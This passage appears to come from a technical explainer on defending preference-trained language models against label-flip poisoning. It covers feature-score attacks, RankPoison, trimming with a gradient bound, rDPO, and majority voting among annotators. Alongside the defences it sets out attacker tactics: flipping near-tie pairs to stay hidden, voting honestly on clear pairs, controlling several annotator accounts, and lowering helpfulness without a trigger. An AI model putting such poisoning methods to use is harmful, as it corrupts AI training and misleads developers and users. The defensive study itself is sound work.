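The attack, which flipped labels by feature score, lowered safety by about 20 points but left chat accuracy slightly above its original level, so a developer who checked only chat would not notice the damage. Flipping just 0.5% of the labels, about 510, lowered the smaller model's safety score by nine points.

Cleaning raised scores by less than two points, and removing pairs at random sometimes changed a score by one point or more. These results measure the reward model's performance after cleaning, not how many of the removed labels were false. The data also contained no deliberately poisoned pairs.

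The method would probably find some flips more easily than others. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its score. The attack by feature score flips the highest-scoring pairs, which would move them to the bottom of the ranking, where cleaning would remove them first. This holds only if the features remain after training on poisoned data. A near-tie has a score close to zero with either label, so most of RankPoison's flips would stay in the middle of the ranking.

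SAFER needs no separately trusted labels, but it uses the existing ones to decide which features are safe, so correct labels have to outnumber false ones. Shi and colleagues leave traits such as helpfulness to later work. For length alone, counting tokens is simpler. Readable features would be more useful for recognising types of padding, such as repeated warnings, though dividing each score by the number of tokens might hide some of that padding.

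### Removing the pairs that could do most damage

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* defends against false labels without trying to find them. Before training, the developer gives each pair the score $s_i = \beta\lVert v\rVert$, where $v$ is the difference between the two answers' features. In a log-linear model, this score is the size of the fixed gradient shift that flipping the label would cause. An attacker cannot change the score by flipping the label, because it is the same whichever answer is marked "chosen". The developer assumes that at most $K$ labels are false and removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. A softer version keeps these pairs at reduced weight, with the smallest weight on the highest score.

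For $N$ pairs, let $s_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th highest score and $\delta$ the highest score that remains after trimming. Whichever $K$ labels the attacker flips, the gradient after trimming differs from the gradient of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

$$\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first part of the bound covers the loss of honest information, and the second covers false labels that survive the trimming. The developer can calculate both without knowing the attacker's target. Under further assumptions, the bound also limits how far the trained chatbot can be from the clean one.

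Whether trimming helps depends on the data and the attack, and the bound does not settle it. If 50 of 1,000 pairs have false labels, the 50 highest scores average 1.5 and the next highest is 1, then the bound is 0.125 + 0.053, or about 0.18. With no defence, the 50 flips could move the gradient by at most 50 × 1.5 / 1,000, or 0.075. The first part of the bound is pessimistic, because the honest pairs that trimming removes may have pulled the gradient in different directions or hardly at all.

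The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, with 30% of the labels flipped. The chatbot was a simple model that ranked existing answers using 384 fixed features. The table shows how far its probabilities moved from those of a model trained on clean data, measured by KL divergence, where 0 means no damage.

| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest scores | Flips aimed at a target |
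|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Reduced weight | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with a penalty for leaving the starting model | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with that penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming works very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs that trimming removes. The targeted attack chose pairs by direction as well as size, and trimming removed only 42% of its flips. Against this attack, trimming alone did more harm than good. Adding the penalty helped, but most of the gain came from the penalty itself, which reduces performance by 0.069 on clean data.

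rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack. A developer who mistakes an attack for carelessness could make the damage nearly four times as large.

Trimming also distorts the model when nobody has attacked the data. With clean labels and $K$ still set to 30%, removing the pairs moved the model by 0.018, and reducing their weight moved it by 0.007. Setting $K$ high to be safe can therefore distort the model, but setting it below the true number of flips voids the guarantee.

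At lower rates of poisoning, the defence can cost more than the attack. In smaller tests on three datasets, ordinary DPO moved by 0.010 to 0.015 when a targeted attack flipped 5% of labels. Trimming with the penalty moved it by 0.024 to 0.039. The defence helped clearly at 20% and 30%, far above the 5% that RankPoison and PoisonBench used. (These figures come from a different measure and are not comparable with the table.)

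How well trimming works against RankPoison would depend largely on the features. If they represented length strongly, trimming would remove pairs with wide length gaps, including correctly labelled ones from which the model learns when a long answer is worth reading. RankPoison's quality filter also skips many of the pairs with the widest gaps, so trimming would miss some of its flipped labels. In a neural network, the scores change during training, and the guarantee no longer applies.

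### Several annotators per pair

A company can also ask several people to label each pair and take the majority vote. Suppose 5% of annotators are hostile and always vote for the longer answer, and the company assigns annotators at random. On a clear pair, where every honest annotator prefers the shorter answer, one vote gives the wrong label 5% of the time. With three votes, at least two have to be hostile, which happens with probability

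$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

On a pair that divides honest annotators evenly, a random annotator votes for the longer answer with probability $0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 = 52.5\%$. One vote therefore shifts the result by 2.5 percentage points. With three votes, the longer answer wins with probability

$$3 \times 0.525^2 \times 0.475 + 0.525^3 \approx 53.7\%$$

a shift of 3.7 points. Majority voting helps the honest side on clear pairs, but on an even pair it enlarges whatever small lead one side has.

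| Honest annotators who prefer the longer answer | Hostile shift with one vote | With three votes | With five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 points | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

Collecting three votes per pair stops helping once about a fifth of honest annotators prefer the longer answer. A stealthy attacker prefers these close pairs. The toy reward model would learn a length preference $w$ from evenly divided pairs of 0.15 with three votes and 0.10 with one. With $\beta = 0.1$, these preferences multiply the odds of a long answer by 4.5 and 2.7 respectively.

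The company can avoid enlarging the shift by training on the share of votes each answer received. The shift then stays at 2.5 points on even pairs but goes back to 5 on clear pairs. A mixed rule would use the majority when votes are nearly unanimous and the shares otherwise, though it needs more than three votes to work well.

Counting how often each annotator picks the longer answer on evenly matched pairs would expose a careful attacker whom agreement rates would miss. If he votes honestly on clear pairs and always picks the longer answer on evenly matched ones, he agrees with an honest annotator on half of the evenly matched pairs, the same rate as between two honest annotators. But the probability that an honest annotator would pick the longer answer on ten evenly matched pairs in a row is about one in a thousand.

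The calculation assumes that hostile annotators are spread at random, but someone who controls several accounts could cast two of the three votes on the same pair. Voting also doesn't protect against a vendor's employee or a training platform changing the labels afterwards.

### What each defence would catch

Few of these methods have faced a real poisoning attack on length or helpfulness, so most of this table follows from how they work.

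| Defence | Trusted data it needs | Would probably catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length correction | None to apply it, a clean comparison to set its strength | A general push towards longer answers | Lower quality at the same length |
| Influence functions | Trusted pairs that expose the fault | Flips that share a direction, including near-ties | Backdoors whose trigger is absent from the trusted pairs |
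| Feature scores | None, if most labels are honest | Flips on pairs with a clear difference in the trait | Near-ties, and traits without a readable feature |
| Trimming | None, but an upper limit on the number of flips | Flips on pairs whose answers differ most | Flips chosen for their direction |
| Majority vote | None | A few hostile annotators on clear pairs | Close pairs, and changes made after the vote |

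A length correction removes only the length bias that bad labels cause, while the other four defences act on the labels themselves. Loss-based filtering misses much the same attacks as feature scores, and a trigger search can find only attacks that use a trigger. An attacker who wanted slightly less helpful answers everywhere could flip the labels on pairs of nearly equal quality, avoid any pattern in length and use no trigger. Influence functions have the best chance of catching this attack, but only if the company has bought enough careful labels on difficult comparisons to show which answer is more helpful.
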